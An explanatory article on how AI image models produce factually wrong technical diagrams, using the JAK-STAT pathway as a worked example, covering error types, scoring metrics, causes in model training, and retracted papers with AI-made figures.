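# Wrong technical diagrams made by AI image models, and how to catch them

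## What makes a technical diagram wrong?

A technical diagram is a drawing that shows how something is structured or how it works, and whose accuracy can be checked. Examples include anatomical figures, cell-signalling pathways, electrical circuits, flowcharts and the box-and-arrow figures that explain methods in research papers. Image models, which are AI systems that produce pictures from written requests, can now draw these diagrams, and researchers have started to use them for figures in their papers. The drawings tend to look professional, but they may have a label on the wrong part, an arrow that points backwards or a missing part.

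A diagram can be false because a reader can turn most of it into sentences that are either true or false. For example, a biologist reads an arrow marked "activates" from box A to box B as "A activates B". *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) is a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) built from 1,300 illustrations in Nature Portfolio journals. It breaks each figure into small items to check: pieces of text, objects, relations and layout. A relation is a connection shown between two parts, with a direction and a type. For single-panel figures in biology and medicine, the written request alone called for about 67 items on average, including 32 relations.

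### The JAK-STAT pathway as eight relations

The JAK-STAT signalling pathway makes a good worked example. It is short and well understood, and a badly garbled AI-made version of it reached print in a paper on rat stem cells that the journal later retracted. Cells use the pathway to respond to cytokines, proteins that come mainly from immune cells and carry messages between cells. JAK (Janus kinase) is an enzyme that sits on the inner end of the cytokine receptor and phosphorylates other proteins, which means that it attaches phosphate groups to them. STAT is the protein that takes the signal to the nucleus. SOCS (suppressor of cytokine signalling) is a brake. Written out, the pathway is a list of eight relations:

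1. The cytokine binds the receptor.
2. The receptor activates JAK.
3. JAK phosphorylates the receptor.
4. STAT docks on the receptor.
5. JAK phosphorylates STAT.
6. STAT forms dimers (pairs).
7. The dimers enter the nucleus and switch on genes.
8. SOCS inhibits JAK.

KEGG's *JAK-STAT signaling pathway*, an entry in a pathway database, gives the same sequence of events, from cytokine binding to the change in gene expression. *SOCS1 is a critical checkpoint in immune homeostasis, inflammation and tumor immunity* (Bidgood, Keating and colleagues, 2024) describes the intermediate steps and how SOCS proteins inhibit the pathway. It also shows that "the receptor activates JAK" in the list is a simplification. JAK molecules are already attached to the receptor, and when the cytokine brings the receptor chains together, the JAKs switch on by phosphorylating one another or themselves. The two sources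 differ slightly on STAT dimers, since KEGG shows STATs pairing up after activation, while Bidgood and colleagues describe phosphorylation changing the shape of existing pairs. Of the eight SOCS proteins, only SOCS1 and SOCS3 block JAK directly.

None of this makes the list false at its own level of detail, but a more specific drawing leaves less room for simplification. A box marked "SOCS" with a line to JAK is acceptable shorthand, but in a figure of direct inhibition, marking the same box "SOCS5" is an error.

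### Why one false claim is enough

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GenExam*, give image models 1,000 drawing tasks in the style of college exams and mark the results with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a molecule has exactly eight carbon atoms. Their strict score is the share of drawings with no error on any scored item, because they consider an entire image incorrect if it has one wrong atom or a few reversed arrows. Their relaxed score gives 70% of the weight to the yes-or-no questions and 10% each to spelling, logical consistency and readability. If the eight JAK-STAT relations were eight equally weighted questions, a drawing that was perfect except for showing SOCS activating JAK would get a relaxed score of about 0.91. It would fail the strict test, and rightly, since a student who learned from it would think SOCS activates JAK instead of inhibiting it.

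*DisciplineGen-1M* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar rule in its instructions for a judge model, an AI model that scores or criticises diagrams. The judge must reject a drawing for any factual error "no matter how visually polished the figure is", even if the drawing has full marks for clarity and completeness. Under the same instructions, the written description of the drawing does not override real knowledge of the subject. So a picture can match its request in every detail and still be false, because the request was wrong or didn't cover the point. A figure of a known pathway can be checked against what the field knows, but a brand-new method isn't in any textbook, so its figure can only be checked against the paper it belongs to.

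A diagram can look good and still be wrong, so in *SciDiagBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) score layout separately from logical accuracy, and the rendering of each element separately from its content. They worry that a judge model will otherwise see a clear layout, miss a wrong dependency, and overrate the diagram.

The number of claims in a diagram also matters. If a model got each of 67 items in a drawing right 98% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, only about a quarter of its drawings would be free of errors. Real mistakes probably cluster in the hard drawings, which would leave more of the others free of errors, but a model with a high success rate per item can still produce many wrong diagrams.

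The strict rule is too harsh for some purposes. A label that reads "Cytokin" instead of "Cytokine" misleads nobody. *A Formalism-Aware Reward Loop for Handwritten UML-to-PlantUML Generation* (2026), a study of AI models that turn hand-drawn software diagrams into code, separates deviations that preserve the meaning from errors that alter it. How much a fault matters depends on the same distinction, namely whether the reader comes away believing something untrue.

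### The kinds of error

Most faults in technical diagrams fall under one of eight headings. Each has a simple counterpart on a JAK-STAT drawing.

| Kind of error | Example on a JAK-STAT drawing |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong or misplaced label | The nucleus carries the label "receptor" |
| Missing part | SOCS is absent, so the pathway has no brake |
| Invented part | A box reads "JAK4" (the four mammalian JAKs are JAK1, JAK2, JAK3 and TYK2) |
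| Wrong count | The STAT "dimer" has three members |
| Reversed relation | The "phosphorylates" arrow runs from STAT to JAK |
| Wrong type of relation | The line from SOCS to JAK ends in an arrowhead, the sign for activation |
| Wrong proportion or position | JAK sits on the outside of the cell |
| Breach of a drawing convention | The cell membrane, normally a double layer, is a single line |

Some errors in a diagram are easier to spot than others. When Chen (2026), in *Can AI Draw Science?*, asked image models for a different pathway, PI3K/AKT/mTOR, one returned a plausible layout with "MOTOR" and "mTJRC1" where the protein names should have been. Anyone in the field would catch that. A correctly spelled name on the wrong protein is harder to spot, and so is a small omission. *SciFig* (2026), which describes a system for drawing the figures in research papers, shows two of the system's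 failures. Both have reasonable layout, spacing and arrow routing, but one is missing a node from a small network and the other has a wrong formula.

Omissions may well be the more common fault. *Embedding Generative AI into Systems Analysis and Design Curriculum* (2025) analyses 104 corrections that 13 groups of students made to AI-generated data-flow diagrams, which show how information moves through a system. Missing processes, flows or exception paths accounted for 27% of the corrections, bad notation for 15%, and elements that did not belong for 2%. Some of the missing paths were in the written description given to the AI. The count covers only what students noticed, and the task was to translate text into a formal notation, so the proportions may not apply to image models.

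Every diagram leaves something out, so an omission is an error only relative to some statement of what the diagram has to show. Bidgood and colleagues list other controls on the JAK-STAT pathway besides SOCS, including phosphatases, but a simple figure can leave those out. The eight relations also omit a step. According to WikiPathways' *Cytokine signaling through the JAK/STAT pathway*, STAT switches on the genes for SOCS1 and SOCS3, which makes SOCS inhibition a feedback loop. A figure captioned "negative feedback in JAK-STAT signalling" would be incomplete without an arrow for that step. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* addresses this problem by separating what the request demanded, what only the original figure contained, and what neither supports.

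Only some drawing conventions carry meaning. *Systems Biology Graphical Notation* (Rougny, Touré and colleagues, 2019) sets out a shared notation, SBGN, in which each kind of line between two parts has a defined meaning, such as stimulation or inhibition. An inhibition line ends in a bar at right angles to it (Le Novère, 2012, *WHAT IS SBGN*). Replacing that bar with the sign for stimulation changes the claim, so the breach of convention is also a wrong type of relation. Drawing a membrane with one line instead of two usually leaves every relation in the diagram intact. Many figures follow no standard. *Ten simple rules for designing graphical abstracts* points out that a single upward arrow can stand for a movement, an increase or something positive. A figure full of such arrows can be too vague to be false, which also makes it impossible to check.

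Humans make these mistakes too. *SketchJudge* (2026) is a benchmark for marking students' hand-drawn diagrams, and its error labels for flowcharts include missing step, missing label, logic reversal and connection error. *NOMAD* (2025) has similar categories for errors in AI-made class diagrams in UML, a standard notation for software design: missing and extra classes, spurious connections, and arrows in the wrong direction. All of the diagrams in that study were syntactically correct, even when their content was wrong.

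### Pixel images and editable diagrams

The type of file partly determines how easy such errors are to find. An image model normally produces a pixel image, which is stored as a grid of coloured dots. The bar between SOCS and JAK is then a patch of dark dots. The file doesn't record that the dots form a bar or that the bar joins two proteins, so a program has to interpret the picture before it can list any relations.

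An editable diagram stores the drawing as code or as separate shapes. In Graphviz, a language for drawing networks, the last of the eight relations is the single line `SOCS -> JAK [arrowhead=tee]`, where "tee" draws the flat bar. Exchanging the two names reverses the relation, and deleting the part in brackets turns inhibition into an ordinary arrow. A program can list every such line, and a person can change one without affecting the rest. In *DisciplineGen-1M*, Wang and colleagues replaced the labels in drawings written in TikZ, another drawing language, with numbered blanks, and the resulting pictures were identical to the originals except at the labels.

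Formats differ in how much they record. SVG, a common format for line drawings, keeps text as text, so *DiagramEval* (Liang and You, 2025) collects a diagram's words by scanning the SVG file. But an SVG arrow is often just a line between two points, with no record of what it joins, so *DiagramEval* uses an AI model to identify the connections from the rendered picture. Saving a diagram from any of these formats as a PNG or JPEG reduces it to pixels. Graphviz also doesn't check whether a connection is correct, so it will draw `JAK -> SOCS` as neatly as the correct line.

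### Precision, recall and F1

Someone can check a generated drawing by comparing a list of its contents with a list from a reference figure, the human-made or expert-approved drawing that serves as the standard. Liang and You count true positives (TP), which are items in both lists; false positives (FP), which are items only in the generated drawing; and false negatives (FN), which are items only in the reference. Precision is the share of drawn items that are in the reference, and recall is the share of reference items that are in the drawing. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low.

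$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A JAK-STAT drawing that gets five of the eight relations right, reverses one and leaves out two shows six relations, so its precision is 5/6, or 0.83. Its recall is 5/8, or 0.63, and its F1 is 0.71. The reversed arrow lowers both precision and recall because it adds a false relation and leaves the true one missing.

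Recall and precision trade off against each other. In Liang and You's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet put about 32 text elements in each diagram, compared with about 11 for Llama 4 Maverick, and had higher recall but lower precision. Both models have long been superseded.

F1 also depends on what counts as a match. Liang and You compare directed paths between parts, so an arrow straight from A to C matches a reference that goes from A through B to C. This is sensible when B is a minor step. But their paths have a direction and no type, so a drawing in which SOCS activates JAK instead of inhibiting it would get a perfect score. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* gives a relation that the judge accepts as present half its mark for the right type and half for the right direction. Half marks are fine for comparing models, but they don't help an editor decide whether to print a figure.

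### False, undisclosed and faked

Arguments about AI figures often confuse three different faults. A false diagram contains an untrue claim, whether a person or an AI drew it. An undisclosed AI-made diagram breaks a journal's rules about declaring the use of AI, even if every arrow in it is correct. A faked experimental image, such as an invented micrograph, is presented as a record of an experiment that never took place.

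Unlike a faked micrograph, a false diagram is a matter of correctness. Someone who knows the biology can tell from the drawing alone that an arrow is reversed. The same knowledge may be useless against a faked micrograph, which can show exactly what a real experiment would have shown. The lie is about where the picture came from, and exposing it takes the raw data or traces of manipulation. The benchmarks are limited along the same lines. *SciDiagBench*, by Wang and colleagues, excludes photographs and other pictures that a sensor has to capture, and *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* excludes experimental results and imaging outputs.

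Disclosure is a separate matter again. The rat paper named its image model openly, and its figures were still wrong.

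## Why do image models produce convincing diagrams with errors in them?

An image model can introduce an error at any stage between reading a request and finishing the picture. Suppose a biologist asks for a diagram of the JAK-STAT pathway with negative feedback. The system first has to interpret "negative feedback" as a request to include SOCS. It then has to determine which proteins appear, which connections join them and roughly where everything goes. Finally, an image generator renders the picture. A mistake in any of these steps can produce the same error, such as a missing line from SOCS to JAK.

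Early systems had no separate planning stage. They converted the request into numbers and passed these to the generator, which worked out the content as it drew. In newer systems, a language model does much of the planning. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, describes a "thinking mode" that adds reasoning and live web search. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* reports that the model plans the composition and spatial relationships before it generates any pixels. Fortin and Raisinghani's *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model* explains that Google built Nano Banana Pro on a language model, Gemini 3 Pro. Even with a good plan, the diagram can be wrong, because the way generators learn to draw makes it uncertain that they will follow the plan.

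### How a generator learns to draw

Many image generators use diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to a real picture, and a neural network has to estimate the noise from the spoiled picture and its caption. In the standard version, the training error is

$$\text{error} = \lVert \varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon}(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise that the program added, $x_t$ is the noisy picture, $t$ is the noise level, $c$ is the caption and $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is the network's estimate. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the request in place of the caption.

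The training formula adds up squared errors over the whole picture, with no separate term for proteins or arrows. An inhibition bar and an activation arrowhead would both fit in a patch of 20 by 20 dots, which is 0.04% of a picture measuring 1,024 by 1,024, so confusing the two adds very little to the total error. Many generators work on a compressed version of the picture, which changes these numbers, but small details still count for little. A perfect network would still draw the bar correctly, because the formula counts a wrong line ending as an error like any other. Real networks are imperfect, and training most strongly corrects the mistakes that change many dots.

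Autoregressive generators work more like language models. They treat a picture as a sequence of tokens, which are codes for pieces of the image, and predict each token from the request and the tokens before it. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro)* lists a one-megapixel picture as 1,120 output tokens, although this figure doesn't show how the model turns tokens into pixels. Training rewards the network for predicting the tokens of real pictures, so it may penalize a reversed arrow as only a few wrong tokens out of a thousand. An early mistake can also spread, because later tokens continue from it.

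*Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well diffusion models learn relations between parts of a picture. The models were trained on pictures of four handwritten digits, one in each corner, in which the top two digits always had the same sum as the bottom two (2 + 9 and 7 + 4, for example). Two types of network learned to draw clean digits, but at first most of their pictures broke the rule. With more training, one type followed it in about 90% of pictures and the other in only 21%. Fewer than 0.5% of the better network's pictures showed a valid combination from outside the training set, so it had mostly memorised its examples. In a second test, the pictures were rows of 16 brackets in which left and right brackets each had to appear an even number of times. About half of the generated rows followed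 the rule, no better than chance.

Lu and colleagues propose "local generation bias" as the explanation. When they measured which parts of the noisy picture influenced the top-left digit, they found that the weaker network relied mostly on the top-left corner, so it was drawing four good digits separately. A pathway diagram poses a similar problem, because the right ending for a line depends on the proteins at both ends, which may be far apart. *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (2025) found a related pattern, in which diffusion models rarely broke coarse rules about how the features of a picture fit together but had trouble satisfying exact ones.

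These experiments used toy pictures, and the digit and bracket rules were unusually hard to discover because any two symbols looked unrelated on their own. The generators also had no written request telling them the rule. Commercial models do get a request, and often a plan, so these failure rates don't apply to them. But they probably share the general pattern, in which a network can learn what each part looks like long before it learns how the parts must fit together.

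### Errors in the plan and errors in the rendering

In *Sivia*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a diagram loses its content. They generated 1,964 overview figures, which summarise a machine-learning paper's method, for 445 papers. Before any figures were generated, a language model listed 5 to 14 relations that each paper's figure had to show and linked each relation to a passage in the paper. Three human raters split the work of marking every required relation in every figure as correct, omitted, ambiguous or incorrect, without knowing what input had produced the figure. They made 17,973 judgments on 4,033 required relations.

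About 36% of the judgments were not "correct", and 63% of those were omissions, so the generators left out nearly a quarter of the relations the raters looked for. The score covers only required relations, so it wouldn't count a connection the model invented unless that connection made a required one wrong.

The study also compared three inputs: a short brief about the figure, the brief plus an overview figure from another paper, and the brief plus a list of relations that a language model had extracted from the target paper. Adding the list raised the share of correct relations by 4, 15 and 20 percentage points in groups of 50, 100 and 295 papers. In the largest group, it also cut the omission rate from 28% to 16%. Adding the other paper's figure lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points, and a carefully matched figure did no better than a random one in the only group where the two were compared.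 This makes sense, because another paper's diagram can suggest a layout but can't supply the target paper's relations.

Yuan and colleagues traced two failures back through the process to see where each began:

- **A planning error.** For a figure of AI-Researcher, a system that automates research, the source paper describes checking code against an implementation plan. That check never entered the list of relations, so the generator had no instruction to draw it.
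- **A rendering error.** For a figure of Mobile-Agent-RAG, a system that operates a phone, both the list and the final prompt required the system to look at the screen again after each action. The generator made two pictures from this one prompt. One showed the second look and met all eight requirements, while the other left it out and met seven.

The two errors need different remedies. A more thorough reading of the source would fix the first, but the prompt for the second was already right, so someone has to check the picture or generate it again. Yuan and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and didn't count how many errors were of each kind. The 16% omission rate doesn't show this either, because it combines relations missing from the list with relations the generator dropped.

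Wrong relations can be more common than omissions. In a later test on 48 other papers, the same team had a model draw directly from each paper, without a separate planning step. Out of 960 required relations, the pictures omitted 14, left 75 ambiguous and got 185 wrong. After refinement, the team's own drawing system, also called Sivia, got 94% of the relations right, but it still had 40 wrong relations and four omissions. The most likely reason for the difference between the tests is the input, since a short brief leaves out much of what a full paper contains, though the models and the rating procedure may also have played a part. An author who gave the model only a sentence or two should look first for missing parts, while one who gave it a full paper or a detailed plan should be more suspicious of the connections.

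### How the visible signs changed

People used to be able to recognize AI-made diagrams by their bad spelling. The rat paper's figures came from Midjourney, and in 2024 anyone could see that their labels were nonsense. Lu and colleagues show the same fault in everyday pictures, such as road signs made by Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, where the letters look convincing but don't form words.

By 2025, ChatGPT could usually write the words in a diagram but often attached them to the wrong things. Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025) reproduces a test in which Gary Smith asked GPT-5 for a possum with five labelled body parts. The animal looked reasonably like a possum, but four of the five labels were wrong. The ear and eye labels were close, while the line from "nose" led to a leg and the line from "tail" led to a foot. A commenter noticed that the words were in sensible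 places but the lines pointed to the wrong parts. The blog's own requests for a cat and a human hand produced similar mistakes. GPT-5 did better in a single trial with an uploaded picture, which suggests that drawing the pointers was harder for it than naming the parts. However, another commenter pointed out that one of those labels was on an empty spot.

Newer models spell almost perfectly on the exam-style tasks in *GenExam*, but figures from research papers, which use many specialised terms, are harder. *SciIR* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 800 requests based on figures in *Nature* and *Nature Communications*. A picture passed on text only if every label checked had the right spelling and position. Nano Banana Pro passed 90% of the time, and GPT-Image-1, an OpenAI model from 2025, passed 41%. Among open models, the best diffusion model, a version of Qwen-Image, passed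 15%, and the best autoregressive model passed 8%. Qwen-Image also produced the garbled protein names in Chen's pathway test, where another model, Ideogram v3, drew a decorative abstraction with no labels.

The 90% may be too high, because the judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, belongs to the same family as Nano Banana Pro. Its scores correlated fairly well with those of human experts (r = 0.69), but they could still be biased towards Nano Banana Pro. Even if the 90% is accurate, one picture in ten had at least one bad label. Spelling is also hard to improve through training. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen-Image on more than 80,000 scientific figures and added a language model to plan each picture. The share of pictures that showed scientific processes correctly rose from 37% to 53%, but the share with correct text stayed at 15%.

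Once the spelling is right, the remaining errors are harder to see. For *SciDiagramEdit*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 364 figures that researchers had revised between two versions of a paper, and asked AI models to make the same changes. GPT-Image-2 satisfied 88% of the items on their checklists, up from 52% for its predecessor, GPT-Image-1.5. In one clean drawing, though, it drew a smooth curved arrow to the wrong panel. The arrow looks fine, so a reader has to know the method to notice the error.

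Sun and colleagues also measured visual appeal automatically, on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-Image-1.5, which got nearly half of the checklist wrong, had the highest score at 50.8. GPT-Image-2 scored 49.6, and the researchers' own revisions scored 48.3.

### False requests

Errors can also come from a mistake in the request. If a student asks for a figure in which SOCS activates JAK, the model could correct the mistake, or it could draw what the student asked for.

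Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Claims, Credible Images*, tested how commercial models handle requests to depict false claims. They wrote 1,000 false claims about real people, places and organisations, in fields that included science and health, and five people checked that the claims were false. The researchers then asked the models to present each claim in ten formats, such as a newspaper page, an official document or a textbook page. Separately, they asked the same models whether each claim was true.

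| Model | Claims it identified as false when asked | Plain requests that produced a picture of the false claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Image-2 | 100% | 77% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 100% | 56% |
| Grok Imagine 2.0 | 58% | 89% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash | 46% | 73% |

The first two models identified every claim as false but still drew most of them, because nothing made them apply that knowledge before drawing. The other two often failed to recognize that a claim was false. Ye and colleagues suggest having the model check the facts before it generates the picture, which is easy to try.

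The test covered news and textbook-style images rather than technical diagrams, and its claims were deliberate falsehoods. An author's honest mistake would usually be smaller, such as an outdated mechanism or two swapped protein names, and a model might be more or less likely to catch it. Still, the results give authors a reason not to treat a finished drawing as confirmation that their biology is correct.

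### Damage to a correct figure

Authors also give image models correct figures and ask for better-looking versions. Even a small change to a pixel image requires the model to generate the figure again, and the new version may differ in places nobody asked to change, as *SciFig* points out. The arrows can change too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, describes a newer model that edits more consistently and preserves more details, but the card's tables measure safety, not diagram accuracy.

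In *Do You Miss the Nights We Spent Crafting Figures?*, Zhao, Pang and Zhou (2026) used that generation of model to revise 371 published figures from 200 computer-science papers. A language model wrote the instructions from the original figure, its caption and the relevant text. It then compared each result with the source, and faulty drafts went back for repair. Two figures were still unfaithful after two repairs. One connected image inputs to a set of instructions about authenticity, a link that wasn't in the original. The other omitted an update step and added a backwards connection that the paper didn't support.

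Two failures in 371 is about 0.5%, but that is the rate after programs had copied photographs, curves and numerical values back from the originals where necessary. The study doesn't count how many first drafts were wrong. An AI model did the checking, and no independent experts confirmed its verdicts. In one further case, the team had already scored a revision when more checking led them to replace it. An author who uploads a figure to a chatbot and asks for a cleaner look gets none of these safeguards, so a single unchecked redraw is probably riskier, though nobody has measured by how much.

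The AI judge rated the revisions that passed as clearer than before, by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. Part of that gain came from explanations that the model had moved from the caption into the picture, each of which is a new claim for the author to check.

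## Which wrong AI-made figures were published, and how did they pass review?

Researchers found most of the errors described so far by testing for them. Errors in published papers usually become known only if a reader notices them and complains, which has happened with a few AI-made figures since 2024. Two papers, one about rat stem cells and one about autism, had figures so garbled that people joked about them on social media. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, retracted a third paper partly because of an AI-generated figure, although nobody seems to have reported a factual error in that figure.

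### The rat paper

On 13 February 2024, *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published *Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells in relation to JAK/STAT signaling pathway*, a review by Guo, Dong and Hao of how the JAK/STAT pathway affects the stem cells that produce sperm. The authors worked in spine surgery departments in Xi'an, China. They stated in the text that Midjourney had generated the images.

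According to the captions, the first figure showed the isolation, purification and culture of stem cells from rat testes, the second showed the JAK-STAT pathway, and the third showed five ways the pathway regulates the cells. The pathway caption lists five steps, which cover the first seven of the eight relations in the worked example, and the article's text describes the eighth. The article therefore had an adequate written account of the pathway, and anyone could have checked the drawing against the caption underneath it.

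The labels and connections in the pathway drawing were badly wrong. Two days after publication, science-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik went through the figures in *The rat with the big balls and the enormous penis* (2024), on the blog Science Integrity Digest. The pathway's labels included "signal bıidimg the recetein" and "dimimeriom eme", which look like garbled versions of "signal binding the receptor" and "dimerization". Others, such as "Sinkecler", don't resemble anything. ResearchHub's *Frontiers in Cell Developmental Biology Midjourney Edition* describes the connections as JAK interacting with JAK, which interacts with another JAK, which interacts with "STA" and "TAT".

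The first figure, which was worse, showed a rat sitting upright with four testicles and a penis larger than its body. Its labels included "testtomcels" and "dck", though "rat" was spelled correctly, and an inset showed "sterrn cells" in a Petri dish with a serving spoon. Bik compared the cells in the third figure to pizzas. VentureBeat's *Science journal retracts peer reviewed article containing AI generated nonsensical images* (2024) describes graphics in a clear and colourful scientific style, with misspellings that become visible on zooming in. That description fits the pathway figure, but the rat's anatomy was visibly wrong without zooming in.

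The journal received the paper on 17 November 2023 and accepted it six weeks later. An editor and two reviewers handled it. The publisher disclosed in the *Frontiers statement concerning the article "Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells"* (2024) that one reviewer had "raised valid concerns about the figures" and asked for revisions. The authors didn't respond to the request, and the journal published the paper anyway. Bik had concluded from the published paper that none of the three had looked at the figures, but she was wrong about at least that reviewer.

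Frontiers didn't say which reviewer had objected. The reviewer who hadn't was apparently Jingbo Dai of Northwestern University, who said in Vice's *Scientific Journal Publishes AI-Generated Rat with Gigantic Penis In Worrying Incident* that the review covered only the paper's "scientific aspects". Because the authors had cited Midjourney, Dai thought the publisher should decide about the images.

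Researchers on X noticed the figures within two days of publication. On 15 February, Frontiers posted an expression of concern and announced an investigation, according to Ars Technica's *Scientists aghast at bizarre AI rat with huge genitals in peer-reviewed article* (2024). Vice describes a notice from the same day in which Frontiers claimed it had already corrected the article but didn't specify what it had corrected. Frontiers retracted the article on 16 February, three days after publication.

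In its formal notice, *Retraction* (2024), the Frontiers Editorial Office wrote that the article didn't meet the journal's standards of editorial and scientific rigour, and that readers had raised concerns about "the nature of its AI-generated figures". The notice doesn't list any wrong labels or parts, so someone who had never seen the rat couldn't tell from it whether the figures were false or just AI-made.

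A Frontiers spokesperson later said in Gizmodo's *Science Journal That Published 'Rat Dck' AI Gibberish Speaks Out* that the "continued use" of images that broke the guidelines "went unnoticed". This appears to conflict with the earlier statement, since a reviewer had noticed the images. Both accounts can be true if the spokesperson meant that nobody checked whether the authors had replaced the figures after the reviewer complained.

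### The autism paper

On 19 November 2025, *Scientific Reports*, a journal in the Nature Portfolio, published a paper by a single author at the Anhui Vocational College of Press and Publishing in China. The paper described a system for diagnosing autism with TabPFNMix, an AI model that makes predictions from tables of data, and SHAP, a method for estimating how much each input contributed to a prediction. The system was meant to give doctors and parents diagnoses they could understand.

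The first figure was captioned "Overall working of the framework presented as an infographic", according to Freethought Blogs' *Don't trust anything from the Anhui Vocational College of Press and Publishing* (2025). It showed unlabelled charts, a multicoloured brain in a corner, a bicycle, and a woman whose legs went through an examining table. Its labels included "runctitional", "frymbiai" and "Factor Fexcectorn". A commenter on the blog recognised some real machine-learning terms in it, such as "dropout" and "validation", in no sensible arrangement.

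The label "Factor Fexcectorn" is a different kind of error from a reversed arrow. Readers can't interpret it as a statement about how the system works, so there is hardly anything to call true or false. Judged against the caption, the figure's main fault is omission, because it doesn't explain the method it was supposed to explain.

Rafal Marszalek, the journal's editor-in-chief, said in nobreakthroughs' *Riding the Autism Bicycle to Retraction Town* that two independent reviewers had examined the paper over two rounds and supported acceptance. He called the outcome "a case of human error" and said that the handling editor had a strong record on other papers.

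Several readers posted concerns about the figure on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, and it then spread on social media. The journal added a warning to the paper on 28 November, nine days after publication, and retracted it in early December, within 19 days of publication. The preprint server Research Square then withdrew its copy, with a notice dated 8 December on the page for *Bridging the Gap* (2025).

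Marszalek said the reason was confirmed concerns about "the methodology and one of the figures". So the journal treated the figure as a fault in the science, not just a breach of its rules on AI images.

The figure also led people to read the rest of the paper, which had less obvious problems. The nobreakthroughs article quotes Nick Erickson, who is listed on the web pages for TabPFNMix, the model used in the paper. He had only glanced at the paper but found two mistakes in its description of the model. The author had expanded "PFN" as "pattern fitted network" instead of "prior fitted network", and had called the model suitable for large datasets when it works only on small ones. Erickson still thought the model was a reasonable choice for the paper's 120 cases. Some PubPeer users suspected that references were invented, but nobreakthroughs checked and found that they existed. Emory University's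 *Medical Frymbial* mentions another complaint, that many of the citations didn't support the passages they were attached to.

If the author had used a better image model and got a tidy flowchart with a box marked "pattern fitted network", the figure would still have contained one of the errors Erickson found, but without a bicycle to draw attention to it.

### The PNAS commentary

The third case is mainly about references. On 29 September 2025, *PNAS* published "Curiouser and curiouser", a commentary by two authors at Israeli universities. It discussed lymphoid structures, a kind of immune tissue, in the membranes around the ageing brain, and included one figure made with generative AI. The journal retracted the commentary on 6 July 2026.

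*谁的锅？* (roughly, "Whose fault?"; 李 and 梅, 2026) describes the retraction notice. The journal's editors couldn't verify some of the citations in the commentary, whose authors explained that they had used Microsoft Copilot to convert a list of PubMed IDs into formatted references and hadn't checked the output before submitting. The commentary had more than ten references, and most weren't in any public database.

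The figure was a second reason. *PNAS* doesn't allow authors to use AI image generators unless the software itself is the subject of the research, and it holds authors responsible for checking whatever AI produces. The account of the notice doesn't mention a wrong label, a missing part or a false connection. On the available evidence, the figure broke the rules, but it's unclear whether it was also wrong. An immunologist could probably tell in a few minutes, but nobody appears to have published such a check.

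The commentary shouldn't count as a known case of a false diagram. Its retraction also came about differently from the first two. The figure wasn't funny, and the editors' concern about the references led to the retraction, rather than a crowd of readers. Without the bad references, the figure might well still be in the journal.

### Two rulers and a DNA base

Two further cases involve photographs, which are not strictly technical diagrams, but each photograph contained a ruler with markings that anyone can check.

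The first appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 18 April 2026. It showed a tape measure above black airway casts taken from an 87-year-old man with lung damage from a forest fire. A PubPeer commenter noticed that the numbers on the tape were out of order. The authors replied that they had used an AI tool to straighten the tape, which someone had placed crookedly during an emergency, and hadn't changed any clinical information. The journal retracted the case study on 29 April, 11 days after publication. Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026) quotes the notice, in which the authors said they had been unaware of the journal's policies on image manipulation.

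The authors' explanation is plausible. Ordinary photo software would have moved the ruler without changing its numbers, but an AI tool that redraws a picture can make changes nobody asked for, as it can in a diagram.

The second ruler is in a paper on nasopharyngeal cancer that the *Journal of Translational Medicine* published online on 22 December 2025. In November 2026, internet users in China pointed out that one centimetre on the ruler had 12 divisions instead of 10, and suspected that AI had generated the images. The paper's first page also gives the address as "Changsha, Human" instead of "Changsha, Hunan". According to IT之家's *顶刊论文中的实验图片被质疑用AI生成，湖南省科技厅同步核查学术不端* (2026), Hunan's science department told the authors' hospital to investigate and began its own inquiry. As of 18 November, neither had announced a result, so AI use remains an allegation.

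In June 2024, *Scientific Reports* published a paper about using DNA codes for cybersecurity, which it later retracted. The editors' *Retraction Note* lists many problems, including nonsensical phrases, nonexistent references, citations that didn't match the text, and a figure with a wrong label that repeated thymine. Thymine is one of the four bases of DNA, so the figure may well have left out one of the other three. The mistake is easy to miss because the word is spelled correctly and belongs in the drawing. The editors don't say whether AI made the figure, and people make this sort of mistake too. Still, this is the only one of these notices that identifies a specific error in a diagram.

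### Where the checks failed

In the rat case, a reviewer looked at the figures and asked for changes, but the authors could ignore the request and still get their paper published. A journal could prevent that, without better image detection or more expert reviewers, with a rule that no paper is accepted while a reviewer's request is unanswered.

It was also unclear who was responsible for the figures. Frontiers' policy, as Vice quotes it, made authors responsible for checking that AI-generated figures were accurate, but Dai thought the publisher should decide about them. Frontiers' process included "initial quality checks" by its research integrity team and the handling editor before peer review, according to Gizmodo. Frontiers had also advertised that its automated assistant, AIRA, could assess the integrity of figures. VentureBeat points out that AIRA either missed the images or wasn't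 used. Each of these checks may have made the others seem less necessary.

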